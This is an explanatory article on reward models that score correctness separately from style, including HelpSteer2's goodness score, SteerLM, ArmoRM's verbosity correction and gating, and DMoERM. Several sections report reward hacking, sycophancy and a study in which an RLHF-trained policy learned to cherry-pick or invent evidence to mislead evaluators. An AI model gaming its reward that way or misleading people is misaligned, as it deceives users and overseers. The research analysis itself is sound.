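# Attribute-decomposed reward models that score correctness separately from style

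## What a reward model is and why it can favour style over correctness

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers. Chatbot developers use one during training. A language model, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that its later answers score higher. Developers use a reward model in place of human judges, who could not grade the huge number of answers that a training run produces.

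Most reward models, known as scalar reward models, give a single overall score. An attribute reward model instead gives several named ratings, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. People who build attribute reward models hope, among other things, that rating correctness separately will stop a policy from sacrificing accuracy for an appealing style. They worry about this because of how developers produce the single score.

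### Learning from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to short summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Hired labellers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The team then built a reward model by taking a language model, adding an output layer that gives one number, and training it to predict the labellers' choices. The reward model scored summaries written by the policy, the model being trained, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of summary more likely. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate examples.

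The middle step rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, every item has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives scores $r$ that can take any value, and the probability then depends only on the gap between two scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

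$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap into a probability. If the two answers score the same, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down.

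The label records which answer won, but nothing in the formula represents why. Any feature that helps predict winners therefore lowers the loss, whether or not it has to do with quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, so an irrelevant feature can be impossible to tell from a relevant one, and collecting more comparisons does not fix this. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes human preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number".

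### A plain answer and a polished one

Suppose a user asks whether pasta takes longer to cook in Denver, a mile above sea level, than on the coast. Answer A reads: "Yes. Water boils at about 95 °C there, so the pasta cooks more slowly." Answer B praises the question, explains air pressure under three bold headings, and wrongly concludes, with complete confidence, that pasta cooks faster in Denver because the water comes to the boil sooner. A labeller in a hurry may still choose B for its headings, its confidence, or its sound explanation of air pressure. Whatever the reason, the dataset will record the same preference for B over A.

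Suppose a reward model trained on many such entries gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 5. From these scores, we can predict only that people will choose B about 73% of the time. Suppose also that each score is the sum of two hidden parts, correctness and polish, each running from 0 to 4. A got 4 for correctness and 0 for polish, while B got 1 for correctness and 4 for polish.

Suppose a policy's current answer is wrong and plain, and scores 1. Fixing the mistake would add 3 points. Adding headings and an assured tone would add 4, and is easier because the same headings and tone work on every prompt, while the correction requires knowledge of boiling points. A correct and polished answer would score 8, so the reward does not force the policy into error. The reward does harm when the policy lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, or when the honest answer is short or hedged.

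Researchers call this kind of outcome reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines as optimization that moves a policy towards answers with a high proxy reward and lower real quality. The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise, as opposed to the quality that the designers want. Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this earlier. When they optimized lightly against an early reward model, labellers liked the summaries better, but with more optimization quality fell, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. Their standard precaution, which most later work kept, was to subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifted away from the model it started as.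 This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It limits how far a policy can go in exploiting the reward model but doesn't change which kinds of answers the reward model scores highly.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how much factual errors affect people's overall judgement of model outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in the outputs, while another group gave the same outputs an overall grade. Factual errors lowered the overall grade, but by much less than a refusal to answer did. Factual errors take work to find, unlike refusals, which are obvious at a glance.

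Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how this problem affects training. Their policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After the policy was trained against a reward model built from public chatbot votes, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely moved. On questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. The policy had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. Evaluators with more time would have caught more errors, but most preference data comes from people whose time is also limited.

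*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that people and reward models sometimes choose a convincing answer that agrees with a user's misconception over a truthful correction. Its researchers made the test deliberately hard by picking the convincing answers from 4,096 attempts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary answers in three large preference datasets and found only a weak preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right.

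These findings are compatible, because optimization can amplify a weak average preference over many steps. But "human raters reward flattery" is too crude a summary, since how much style bias a reward model absorbs depends on who rated the answers and what they were asked. The direction of the bias also varies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, and found that several newer ones now give long answers lower scores, apparently because their developers had worked to remove the earlier bias towards length. All five still scored confident wording above hedged wording when the answer was wrong.

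### Where correctness ends and style begins

Correctness, in the narrow sense, means that an answer is free of errors, but some datasets define it more broadly. For *HelpSteer*, a dataset of rated answers from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) told annotators that a correct answer contains no mistakes and also covers everything the instruction requires. In one training example from their guidelines, the task was to summarize a paragraph about blue light in two sentences, and the answer only copied the paragraph's opening statement. The answer contained nothing false, but it was scored 1 out of 4 for correctness because the summary was missing. Stiennon and colleagues had rated accuracy (whether the summary's statements are in the post) and coverage (whether the summary includes what is important) separately.

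Style is how an answer is presented, which covers its length, formatting, tone and confidence but not its correctness. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses a similar list of features that can sway a score. The list includes verbosity, emoji and exclamation marks, assertive language, and sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user).

Several items on that list can also affect correctness. Length is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer* that people may like longer answers because they contain additional relevant information. If correctness includes completeness, an answer that leaves out a needed fact is less correct. Under the narrow definition, which counts only factual errors, adding a paragraph can instead lower correctness. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in answers written in a cautious tone than in ordinary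 ones, and noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Confidence is also hard to classify as purely a matter of style. "The answer is 95 °C" and "I think the answer is 95 °C" state the same fact, but the second also tells the reader how far to rely on it, and false certainty is arguably an error in itself. Agreeing with the user is a matter of tone unless the user is wrong, in which case it is a mistake. A reward that ignored every item on the list would therefore discard some real information about quality along with superficial style.

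### Giving correctness its own score

The proposal is to have people, or another model, rate correctness separately, train the reward model to predict that rating alongside the others, and combine the ratings with weights that developers can see. For the pasta question, the hidden parts of the score would then be on the table, and a developer could lower the weight on polish:

| Answer | Correctness | Polish | Total with equal weights | Total with polish at one quarter |
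|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, plain | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B: wrong, polished | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| B, with its correctness overrated | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

If style and correctness have equal weights, one extra point for style makes up for one point lost on correctness. If style has a quarter of the weight of correctness, it takes four extra points. Scoring the two separately makes this trade-off explicit, and someone has to choose the weights deliberately.

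Researchers collected separate ratings for different qualities of an answer before the proposal to build reward models from them. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected ratings for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but they used them to examine finished summaries and kept the reward as a single number. Wang and colleagues cite those ratings, and later work by Wu and colleagues on relevance, factuality and completeness in long answers, as the background to *HelpSteer*. They extended the approach to general-purpose prompts, with about 37,000 answers that annotators rated for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They argued that existing preference data did not specify what made one answer more helpful than another, so a model could accidentally learn to favour length. They used the ratings to label training examples, rather than as a reward,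 and trained the policy to write answers that matched requested ratings.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, turned such ratings into a reward. In their hypothetical example, developers who could see that a high score was 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length would know that something was wrong and could change the weighting. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, later broke a published statement of principles for an AI model into 329 separately scored criteria, used 89 of them in their experiments, and trained models on weighted sums of the scores.

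Arguments for such reward models tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

When the reward is a plain weighted sum, its design almost guarantees that a person can see how much each attribute contributed to the score and change the weights. For example, Gaebler and colleagues found an incentive for sycophancy in their fitted weights, penalized it, and got models that responded much less to users' stated opinions. But the weight on a rating called "correctness" does not show what that rating measures.

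That is a question of accuracy, meaning whether the correctness score falls when an answer contains errors and stays the same when only the style changes. In the last row of the table, polish has raised B's correctness rating from 1 to 3, so B ties with the right answer even though the developer has cut the weight on polish to a quarter. There is reason to expect some of this. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, compared their marks with the researchers' own careful check of a subset, and found that the crowdworkers missed more errors when the text was assertive. A reward model that learned to score correctness from ratings like these would also overlook more errors in assertive answers.

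The remaining claim, and the most important one for a finished chatbot, is that scoring correctness separately protects it while a policy is being trained to raise the total score. This is a stronger claim than saying the scores are accurate, because a reward model can rate ordinary answers correctly but misjudge the unusual ones that optimization produces. Penalizing a style feature can also have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small policy against a scalar reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The reward had no term for correctness, so the experiment does not show whether adding one would have prevented the drop in accuracy.

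## How attribute scores are predicted and combined into one reward

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, built a reward with a term for correctness, which the reward in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment lacked. The HelpSteer2 dataset, NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer, has 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes. Helpfulness is how useful the answer is overall. Correctness is defined as broadly as in the first dataset, so an answer loses points for being incomplete as well as for being false. Coherence covers clarity and consistency, complexity is how advanced the language and content are, and verbosity is the amount of detail.

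### Five scores from one hidden state

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which depends on that token and everything before it. The hidden state at the end of an answer therefore depends on the whole prompt and the whole answer. An ordinary language model would use these numbers to predict the next token. Wang and colleagues instead passed them through a linear layer with five outputs, one for each attribute. If $h$ is the hidden state, the predicted rating for attribute $k$ is

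$$\hat r_k = w_k \cdot h,$$

leaving out a possible constant. The layer multiplies every number in $h$ by a weight and adds up the results. Each set of weights $w_k$ is an attribute head. The five heads have separate weights but share the large network that produces $h$, which in these experiments was either Meta's Llama 3 70B or NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B.

Training minimizes a loss, which is the average squared gap between the model's five predictions and the human ratings. Suppose annotators gave the plain, correct pasta answer 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 0 for verbosity, and the model predicts 2.6, 3.5, 3.8, 1.2 and 0.4. The squared gaps are 0.16, 0.25, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, so the loss is 0.13. If the model had predicted 2 for correctness, the squared gap for that attribute would have been 4 and the loss 0.88. The loss weights all five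 attributes equally at this stage, so an error in verbosity raises it as much as an equally large error in correctness.

One reason to train on ratings instead of comparisons is that comparisons discard information. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, as Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on ArmoRM, another attribute reward model.

Another reason is that Bradley–Terry scores may not be comparable across prompts. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt would not change it. A score of 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than a score of 2 on another. Ratings from 0 to 4 have a fixed meaning across prompts, which *HelpSteer2* argues makes the scores easier to use in training a policy.

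Their third argument is that a model trained on comparisons may mistake length for quality, while one that has to predict verbosity as a separate rating can tell the two apart. This is plausible, but the loss doesn't enforce it. Squared error is smallest when a prediction equals the average rating that similar answers receive. If annotators give long answers higher correctness ratings than they deserve, a correctness head that minimizes this error will too, however accurate the verbosity head is.

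### The goodness score

A training algorithm needs one number, so the team combined three of the five ratings into what they call a goodness score:

$$G = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

Complexity and verbosity effectively have a weight of zero, so a long answer neither gains nor loses points for its verbosity rating. The highest possible score is 7.6. If the plain pasta answer gets 3, 4 and 4 on the three attributes, its goodness is 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95. If the polished, wrong answer gets 2, 1 and 4, its goodness is 1.3 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 3.9.

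The team set the weights by searching for the combination that best separated chosen from rejected answers on prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 tasks. Each task consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The correctness weight of 0.8 is therefore the value that worked best for ranking a fixed collection of answers, not a judgment about how much correctness should matter. None of those answers came from a policy trained to raise this score. Because the team fitted the weights to RewardBench, it also could not use RewardBench as an independent check on them.

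Helpfulness is an overall judgement and makes up about a third of the total weight. If annotators favoured polished responses when rating helpfulness, that preference can enter the reward through the helpfulness score, even if their correctness ratings were perfect.

It helps to see how little separates this reward from a scalar one in its final form. Each rating is a weighted sum of the same hidden state, so the goodness score is too:

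$$G = (0.65\,w_{\text{help}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{corr}} + 0.45\,w_{\text{coh}}) \cdot h.$$

A developer could store the bracketed term as a single set of weights, delete the five heads, and have an ordinary scalar reward model that gives identical scores. The attribute model differs in how it got its weights, and keeping the heads lets a developer inspect the ratings and change how much each one counts.

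The team used goodness scores in two kinds of training, one of which was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They first subtracted the mean goodness of the HelpSteer2 answers from each score and divided by the standard deviation, so a reward of 1 meant one standard deviation above the mean. They also applied a KL penalty.

The other method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. A policy wrote ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest goodness became the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. The ratings determine which answers are paired, but the policy learns only from which one won. An answer that won on correctness therefore gets the same label as one that won on coherence, just as in the comparison data that attribute ratings were meant to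 improve on.

### SteerLM sets targets instead of adding up scores

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses attribute ratings without summing them. The policy receives a prompt along with the ratings its answer should get, and writes an answer to match. According to NVIDIA's documentation, RLHF reinforces desired behaviour directly, while SteerLM steers the policy with labels.

The original method had four steps:

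1. Train an attribute prediction model on human ratings. Dong and colleagues used Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset, and kept seven of its attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. Their model wrote its predictions as text, in the form "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. Use this model to label other datasets that have no ratings. Relabelling also evens out differences between strict and lenient annotators.
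3. Train a new language model to reproduce each answer, given the prompt and the labels. Bad answers are useful here as well as good ones, since the labels tell them apart.
4. Ask the new model for answers of the highest quality, label what it writes with the predicted ratings, and train on the results.

Dong and colleagues ran the finished model with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and the other five attributes set to 0. Correctness was not one of the seven attributes. The first HelpSteer dataset added a label for it, partly because the team had noticed factual errors in answers from policies trained on Open Assistant.

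In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues also replaced the text-writing predictor with attribute heads like those described above, which they found worked better. They dropped the fourth step because it gained them little. The labels influenced the policy. Raising the verbosity target increased the average length of its answers from 422 to 1,125 characters.

Setting a target score for each attribute means nobody has to decide how many points of verbosity a point of correctness is worth. For HelpSteer2, the team set targets of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They had previously used 4 for all five, but answers in the new dataset were about three times as long, and asking for maximum verbosity now gave worse results. An answer with a verbosity of 4 would miss the new target, whereas a reward that favoured length would give it extra points.

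Setting a target rating doesn't guarantee that the answer will earn it. A policy that doesn't know how altitude affects boiling can't answer correctly just because its input specifies a correctness of 4. It has learned what answers with that label look like and can imitate their appearance. The original training procedure also never checks whether the policy's answers receive the requested ratings.

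SteerLM 2.0, which the *HelpSteer2* paper introduced, adds such a check. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer and $a$ for the target ratings. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy would write each answer with probability

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The last term is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write the answer. The term before it is the probability, according to the reward model, that the answer has the target ratings. An answer should therefore be likely if both probabilities are high.

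The heads predict single numbers, so the team turned each prediction into a beta distribution, a probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1. They rescaled the prediction to a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and used the parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$, which matched the spread in the training data. A predicted correctness of 3 out of 4 becomes a distribution centred on 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, so a true rating of 1 is almost impossible.

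For each prompt, the original SteerLM policy then writes ten answers. Each answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the ideal policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and the ten weights are scaled to add up to 1. The new policy starts as a copy of the old one, so every answer has a baseline of 0.1 at first. Training makes an answer with a weight of 0.3 more likely and one with a weight of 0.02 less likely, by an amount that depends on how far the weight is from the baseline. The team ran this process twice, using the improved policy to write the answers for the second round.

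SteerLM 2.0 brings the policy closer to its targets as the reward model measures them. If the correctness head overrates confident mistakes, SteerLM 2.0 will make these mistakes more common when the target is 4. It therefore still needs accurate ratings, even without a weighted sum.

### Nineteen ratings in ArmoRM

HelpSteer2's goodness score uses the same weights for every prompt. In a blog post, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but is nearly useless for ranking solutions to a maths problem. Their Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM) predicts many more ratings and adjusts the weights to the prompt. It remains a standard example of an attribute-based reward model. When *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, ArmoRM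 was the only one that predicted named attributes.

The ratings come from eight datasets, which between them supply 19 objectives:

| Dataset | Approximate size | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
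| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score from a judging model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction following, shared with UltraFeedback |

Only three of the 19 objectives (correctness, truthfulness and honesty) deal directly with whether an answer is true or its author is sincere. At least five are overall judgements. The developers kept similar objectives separate because different judges had scored them by different rules. For example, about 200 people in the United States rated correctness for HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated truthfulness for UltraFeedback.

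They rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and trained 19 heads with the same squared-error loss as before. The loss skips any objective for which an answer has no rating, such as code readability for answers from HelpSteer.

Wang and colleagues took the backbone, the network that produces the hidden state, from an existing scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. A team that included four of ArmoRM's five developers had trained that model on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the weights of the 19 heads, which they could do on an ordinary processor once they had saved the hidden states.

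Training only the heads takes little compute, but it limits a correctness head to information that a weighted sum can extract from the existing hidden state. If a network trained to predict overall preferences did not learn to represent the difference between 95 °C and 105 °C, no choice of head weights will recover it. HelpSteer2 avoided this restriction by training the backbone along with the heads. A later design, in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), trains a scalar head and attribute heads together.

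### The verbosity correction

The developers found that most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. This posed a particular problem for them, because they had decided that the weights on the objectives could not be negative. If every score carries some liking for long answers and all the weights are zero or more, the total has to carry it too. So they subtracted a share of the verbosity score from each objective before combining them:

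$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for objective $i$, $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is the predicted HelpSteer verbosity rating, and $\lambda_i$ is a constant that sets the size of the deduction. Each $\lambda_i$ was chosen so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on the reference dataset UltraFeedback.

With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, there is a formula for the constant. Zero correlation means zero covariance, so

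$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}},\, r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})}{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})}.$$

This is the slope of the best-fit line through a plot of the score against verbosity, so the deduction is larger for objectives that rise more steeply with verbosity and zero for those unrelated to it. ArmoRM's developers instead used Spearman correlation, which compares how the two scores rank the answers. Spearman correlation has no such formula, so one has to search for the value that brings it to zero.

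Take two answers to a prompt, and suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.3 for correctness and 0.25 for helpfulness. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is ArmoRM's:

| Answer | Verbosity | Correctness before | Correctness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B: long | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The correction widens A's lead on correctness from 0.12 to 0.30 and narrows B's lead on helpfulness from 0.35 to 0.20.

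### Weights that depend on the prompt

A small gating network then decides how much each adjusted score counts. Its input is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. The backbone has to compute this anyway on its way through the text, so the gate adds almost no cost. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and it ends in a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum

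$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight on objective $i$ for prompt $x$.

The gate's weights can change which answer wins, even when the answers and their ratings stay the same. Suppose that only correctness and helpfulness have any weight. For a factual question, the gate might output 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for helpfulness. Answer A then scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and B scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.66. In this example, A wins whenever correctness has more than 40% of the weight.

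The developers froze the backbone and heads and trained only the gate, using the Bradley–Terry loss on ten datasets containing roughly a million comparisons. For each pair, the loss falls as the weights increase the preferred answer's lead in reward, so humans don't need to specify the weights. The developers also multiplied $R$ inside the loss by a scaling factor that started at 100 and could change during training.

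The factor of 100 is necessary because the scores are close together. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models, to measure the gap between preferred and rejected answers along the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads. The mean gap was about 0.10 on safety pairs and 0.02 on correctness pairs. Without scaling, a gap of 0.02 would correspond to a preference of just over 50%. Multiplying it by 100 gives a gap of 2, which corresponds to a preference of 88%.

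The resulting weights can be surprising. In the example code on ArmoRM's documentation page, Wang and colleagues score an answer to a request for synonyms of "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, the largest coefficient is 0.199 on code complexity, even though the prompt has nothing to do with code. The next largest in magnitude are −0.109 on verbosity and 0.079 on instruction following, so correctness is not in the top three.

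The predicted ratings look more sensible than the weights. For the same answer, ArmoRM predicted 2.8 for helpfulness and 2.9 for correctness, and the human annotator had given 3 for each. The weights fail as an explanation, probably because the 19 scores overlap, so the gate can get nearly the same ranking from many different mixtures, and its loss does not favor the one a person would find natural. Nadaf found such overlap among the directions in ArmoRM's hidden state that correspond to four qualities of an answer. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

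This weakens the claim that developers could tell why an answer scored well. They can see every number that went into the sum, but a large coefficient on "code complexity" for a vocabulary question gives them little information about what affected the reward.

### What the correction and the gate let through

The verbosity correction guarantees only that each adjusted score has zero correlation with predicted verbosity over UltraFeedback as a whole. A score can still favour long answers to medical questions if it disfavours them elsewhere by a similar amount. The correlation can also return during training, because the policy produces answers that are not in UltraFeedback and will drift towards whatever kind of answer the reward model still overrates.

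The deduction also applies whether or not the detail was necessary. Suppose a user asks for every step of a long procedure. With the invented constant of 0.3, a complete answer with a verbosity of 0.9 loses 0.27 from its correctness score, while an answer that leaves out half the steps and has a verbosity of 0.3 loses 0.09. The complete answer still scores higher on correctness only if it led by more than 0.18 before the deduction. HelpSteer's definition of correctness includes completeness, so the correction removes some of what the correctness score is supposed to measure.

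Verbosity is only one part of style. Nadaf ran small tests in which two answers had the same content but one was longer, more confident or more heavily formatted. ArmoRM was almost neutral on length, as its developers intended, but it gave higher scores to the confident and formatted versions. Skywork-Reward, the scalar model in the comparison, gave both lower scores. Nadaf tested only two or three pairs for each feature, far too few to tell how strong the preference is, but the results fit ArmoRM's design, which subtracts only verbosity. ArmoRM also strongly penalized flattering agreement with a false claim, so it does not reward every kind of superficial appeal.

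The gate creates a different difficulty because it is trained on overall preferences, which mix substance with style. Separate heads were meant to avoid that mixing. Suppose a labeller preferred answer B to answer A for its polish, and the loss uses a scaling factor of 10 to keep the numbers readable. With weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on helpfulness, B trails by 0.15 and the loss is 1.70. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B leads by 0.10 and the loss is 0.31. Training on many such labels would move weight from correctness to helpfulness, even if both heads were perfectly accurate.

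The gate takes only the prompt as input, so it can't give extra weight to polish in one particular answer. It can only make correctness count for less on a whole class of prompts. About 80,000 of the comparisons reward correctness, because they come from a dataset built for checking the steps of mathematical solutions. But others come from HH-RLHF and Reddit discussions, where people could prefer an answer for any reason. On the kinds of prompt where those people seldom noticed errors, a well-trained gate will put little weight on correctness.

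Developers can avoid this by leaving out the gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) selected objectives such as honesty, verbosity and safety directly from ArmoRM's 19 scores and combined them using weights the researchers set themselves. This restores control over the trade-off but loses the flexibility that led ArmoRM's developers to add a gate.

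### DMoERM makes each expert a separate model

ArmoRM's developers call their design a mixture of experts, a term for systems in which a gate divides work between specialized parts. Their experts are just the 19 outputs of one linear layer. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) uses the idea more literally, with two levels of experts.

At the outer level, a router assigns each prompt to one of five types: text creation, roleplay, factual questions, opinion questions, and casual chat. Each type has its own reward model. Quan had found that training a reward model on several types together usually made it worse at each one.

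Each of these models contains five or six experts, each responsible for one capability. For text creation, the capabilities are expressiveness, readability, richness of content, logic, and following the request. Each expert is a copy of the reward model for that task with a small set of added trainable weights, a technique called LoRA. This gives every capability its own hidden state, whereas ArmoRM's 19 heads share one.

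The experts learn from comparisons rather than ratings. Quan had Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, judge which of two answers was better on a single capability. He asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and kept only the pairs where the two verdicts agreed. The labels cost about $3,000.

A small neural network then combines the experts. It is trained on people's overall preferences, so the concern about ArmoRM's gate also applies here. The network takes in the experts' hidden states instead of adding up their scores, because Quan expected single scores to hide useful relationships between capabilities. It can combine these states in ways that no list of weights describes, so a developer who finds that readable nonsense gets too high a reward can't fix this by lowering a weight on readability. In roleplay, adding the experts and this network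 raised agreement with human preferences on test pairs from 56% to 68%.

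## What theory says a separate correctness score can guarantee

Suppose training changes a policy's answer so that it loses one point of correctness and gains one point each of helpfulness and coherence. With the HelpSteer2 weights, the goodness score changes by −0.8 + 0.65 + 0.45 = +0.30. The answer earns a higher reward even though the correctness head scored the loss accurately, because a separate correctness score penalizes errors but doesn't stop gains on other attributes from outweighing the penalty.

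### The price of an error

For a reward that is a weighted sum, $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, suppose correctness falls by $d$ points and each other score changes by $\Delta_k$. The trade raises the reward whenever

$$\sum_{k \neq \text{corr}} w_k\,\Delta_k > w_{\text{corr}}\, d.$$

In HelpSteer2, losing one point of correctness lowers the overall score by 0.8. A gain of 1.23 points in helpfulness or 1.78 points in coherence would offset that. Coherence already averages 3.64 out of 4 in the dataset, so improving it can add only about 0.16 to a typical answer's score, and most of the offset has to come from helpfulness. Such trades are uncommon in the data because annotators seldom rated a less correct answer as more helpful. But training pushes a policy towards high-scoring answers, even if they were rare in the data.

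Wang and colleagues standardized the goodness score before using it in PPO. The spreads and correlations they report for the human ratings imply a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a gain of 0.30 becomes a reward of about 0.15. A KL penalty can cancel a gain this small, but in theory the coefficient of 0.003 used for HelpSteer2 is too low to do so. The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.003$, an advantage of 0.15 would multiply the odds of the less correct answer over the other by $e^{50}$. The team trained for only 64 steps, which leaves the policy very far from this optimum, so stopping early probably limited the shift toward less correct answers more than the penalty did.

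A developer could raise the weight on correctness. Helpfulness and coherence ratings stop at 4, so together they can add at most 4.4 to the reward. With a correctness weight above 4.4, gains in the two could never make up for losing a full point of correctness. To ensure the same for a loss of a tenth of a point, the weight would have to exceed 44. Such weights also magnify the correctness head's errors. At 4.4, overrating correctness by a quarter of a point adds as much reward as raising helpfulness and coherence by one point each.

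### Attributes left out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a reward covers only some of the things that people value. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility rises with every one of them. An optimizer raises a proxy as high as it can go. The proxy depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and rises with each of those. All $L$ attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and each has a minimum value.

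Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. Suppose a reward scores only polish and an answer has room for 100 words. Words explaining why water boils at a lower temperature in Denver take up space that could have gone to polish, so the highest-scoring answer leaves the explanation out.

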